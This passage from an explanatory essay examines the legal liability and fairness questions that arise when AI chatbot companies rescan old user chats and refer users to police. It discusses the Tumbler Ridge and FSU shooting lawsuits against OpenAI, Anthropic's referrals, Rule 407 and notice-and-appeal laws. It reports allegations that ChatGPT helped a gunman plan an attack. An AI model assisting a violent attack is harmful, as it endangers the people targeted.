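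The First Amendment argument seems to fit claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter better than claims about the company's decision not to call the police, because those concern its silence.

The plaintiffs may also have trouble meeting the requirement of an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. He then killed one. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood. The warehouse manager's family would meet the requirement more easily, since the March chat named him.

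OpenAI had first tried to have the cases heard in British Columbia, where *Tarasoff* doesn't bind the courts. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported that the company had filed dozens of motions in September. OpenAI argued that many witnesses and records are in the province, and that the shooting involved its police, mental health care and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little.

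As of December 5, Corley does not appear to have ruled on whether the lawsuits can proceed. On December 3, she ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation as reasons to keep the logs secret. The Canadian Press reported that neither the police nor the province had asked her to seal them, and that the province wanted them public.

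### The incentive not to look

In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman whose husband died in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that free speech doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

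A company that has rescanned its archive can't easily make the same argument about the users it flagged. In the invented archive, reviewers would read about 680 chats after the slower check. Suppose they referred 100 of those users to the police, and one of the other 580 later killed somebody. The victim's family could show that an employee had read the killer's plan and not reported it, whereas without the rescan the company could have said that no employee knew about the plan.

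A cautious company might decide not to rescan, or might refer all 680 users, including about 500 harmless ones, but either choice would protect the company more than the public.

A company that avoids rescanning could still be liable if a court finds that it should have looked, just as *Tarasoff* covers dangers a therapist should have recognized. But no US court appears to have held that a chatbot company must rescan old conversations, so for now the legal risk from a known hit is much clearer than the risk from one the company never found. It would also be hard for outsiders to tell that a company had chosen not to look. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained in an NPR article carried by OPB that the only people examining safety systems are those who profit from them.

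Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces the liability problem for attacks that have already happened. If someone makes a change after an injury, and the change would have made that injury less likely, plaintiffs can't use it to prove negligence or a defective product. Otherwise, a shop owner might hesitate to repair a broken step for fear that the repair would be used as evidence of fault. A company that improves its detector after an attack gets the same protection.

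The protection is limited in several ways:

- Plaintiffs can use the improvement for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the company denies this.
- The rule concerns what a jury may hear, so plaintiffs may still obtain documents about the new detector before trial.
- Many courts apply the rule to a repair but not to the investigation that led to it. They might therefore admit the results of a rescan. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, took a broader view in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), which excluded evidence of a police department's internal investigation.
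- The rule doesn't apply to measures taken before an injury. If the rescan flags the warehouse chat in October and the user kills the manager in December, the manager's family can use the October hit as evidence.

The last limit matters most, because the purpose of a rescan is to find people who haven't attacked anyone yet.

Congress has dealt with a similar incentive before. In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it screened its bulletin boards. Companies that screened nothing seemed safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that moderate content. It isn't clear whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes or a company's failure to call the police. Legislators could similarly protect companies that rescan in good faith and follow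 reasonable procedures, while leaving them liable if they ignore a threat their own reviewers consider credible.

Reading users' chats also creates a legal risk. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

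### What a wrong or late referral can do

The known referrals appear to have started with recent conversations, but they show what a user might face after a rescan. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals by Anthropic. In one, a user told Claude on a Friday in August 2026 that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

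The other user was the Florida woman who allegedly threatened to attack a sheriff's office. She later wrote that she had a new gun. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary (TechSpot, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary*, 2026). She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). In the South Korean case, Radar Digital reported that police found no dangerous materials.

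None of this proves that Anthropic was wrong to make the reports. A claim to have a gun, made with a named target, may well justify a police visit, even if it turns out to be a joke. But officers could question these people while the messages were fresh. If police visit someone in October about a chat from March, that person may not even remember writing it.

Police visits can be dangerous for people with mental illness. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, which began in 2015, recorded signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. A user who was in crisis in March may have recovered by October, in which case a visit would carry the same risks without preventing any harm.

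Referrals may also discourage people from seeking help. No published study appears to have measured this among chatbot users, but Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013. Many of the readers who stayed away were presumably just curious.

Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates in US states before and after they introduced *Tarasoff*-style duties, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The study didn't observe what happened in therapy, and many other things affect homicide rates, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Still, it is a serious reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer.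 Rescanning could discourage disclosure more than live scanning, because users would know that a company might reinterpret anything they had ever typed.

### Notice and appeal

Users who lose an account can usually appeal, and some appeals succeed. Referrals to the police are much less transparent. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's policies don't specify who decides to call the police, how quickly, or by what threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to promise to tell users about a referral, so users may first learn of one when the police contact them. By then, an appeal to the company would be too late to get the chat back from the police.

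Some laws require companies to notify users or hear their complaints. In Canada, a company must notify the user in writing after an emergency disclosure. If it reported a suspected crime instead, the police can object to its telling a user who asks. In the EU, a company covered by the Digital Services Act must explain why it suspended an account and say whether it used automated detection. Online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide them.

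The United States collects a little information about referrals that don't lead to charges. The Stored Communications Act requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year how many accounts providers have disclosed to the Justice Department under the emergency exception. The report must also summarize the grounds for disclosure in cases the department closed without charges. The report doesn't cover disclosures to local police, and it would omit chatbot referrals if the Act doesn't apply to chatbots.

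Whether it is fair to act on an old hit depends on what has changed since the chat. If the company already prohibited planning violence in March and only its detector has improved, the user had fair warning and the company has just caught him late. If it introduced the rule in July, banning his account would punish him for something it allowed when he wrote it. A referral isn't meant as a punishment, so the company can reasonably apply a new reporting threshold to an old chat, provided it has reason to think the danger still exists.

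To appeal properly, the user would need to see the chat, its date and the rule in force at the time. He might also need longer than usual to reply, especially if he has stopped using the service and rarely checks the email address on his account. A different reviewer should handle the appeal. The company should count several old hits from one rescan as a single offense.

The police need the date too. If the company sends them the warehouse chat without clearly stating that it is seven months old, an officer may read "I'm going to shoot him" as a plan for this week. The company should also include later messages that make an attack seem less likely, such as the one about the new job, and tell the police promptly if it learns that its report was wrong.
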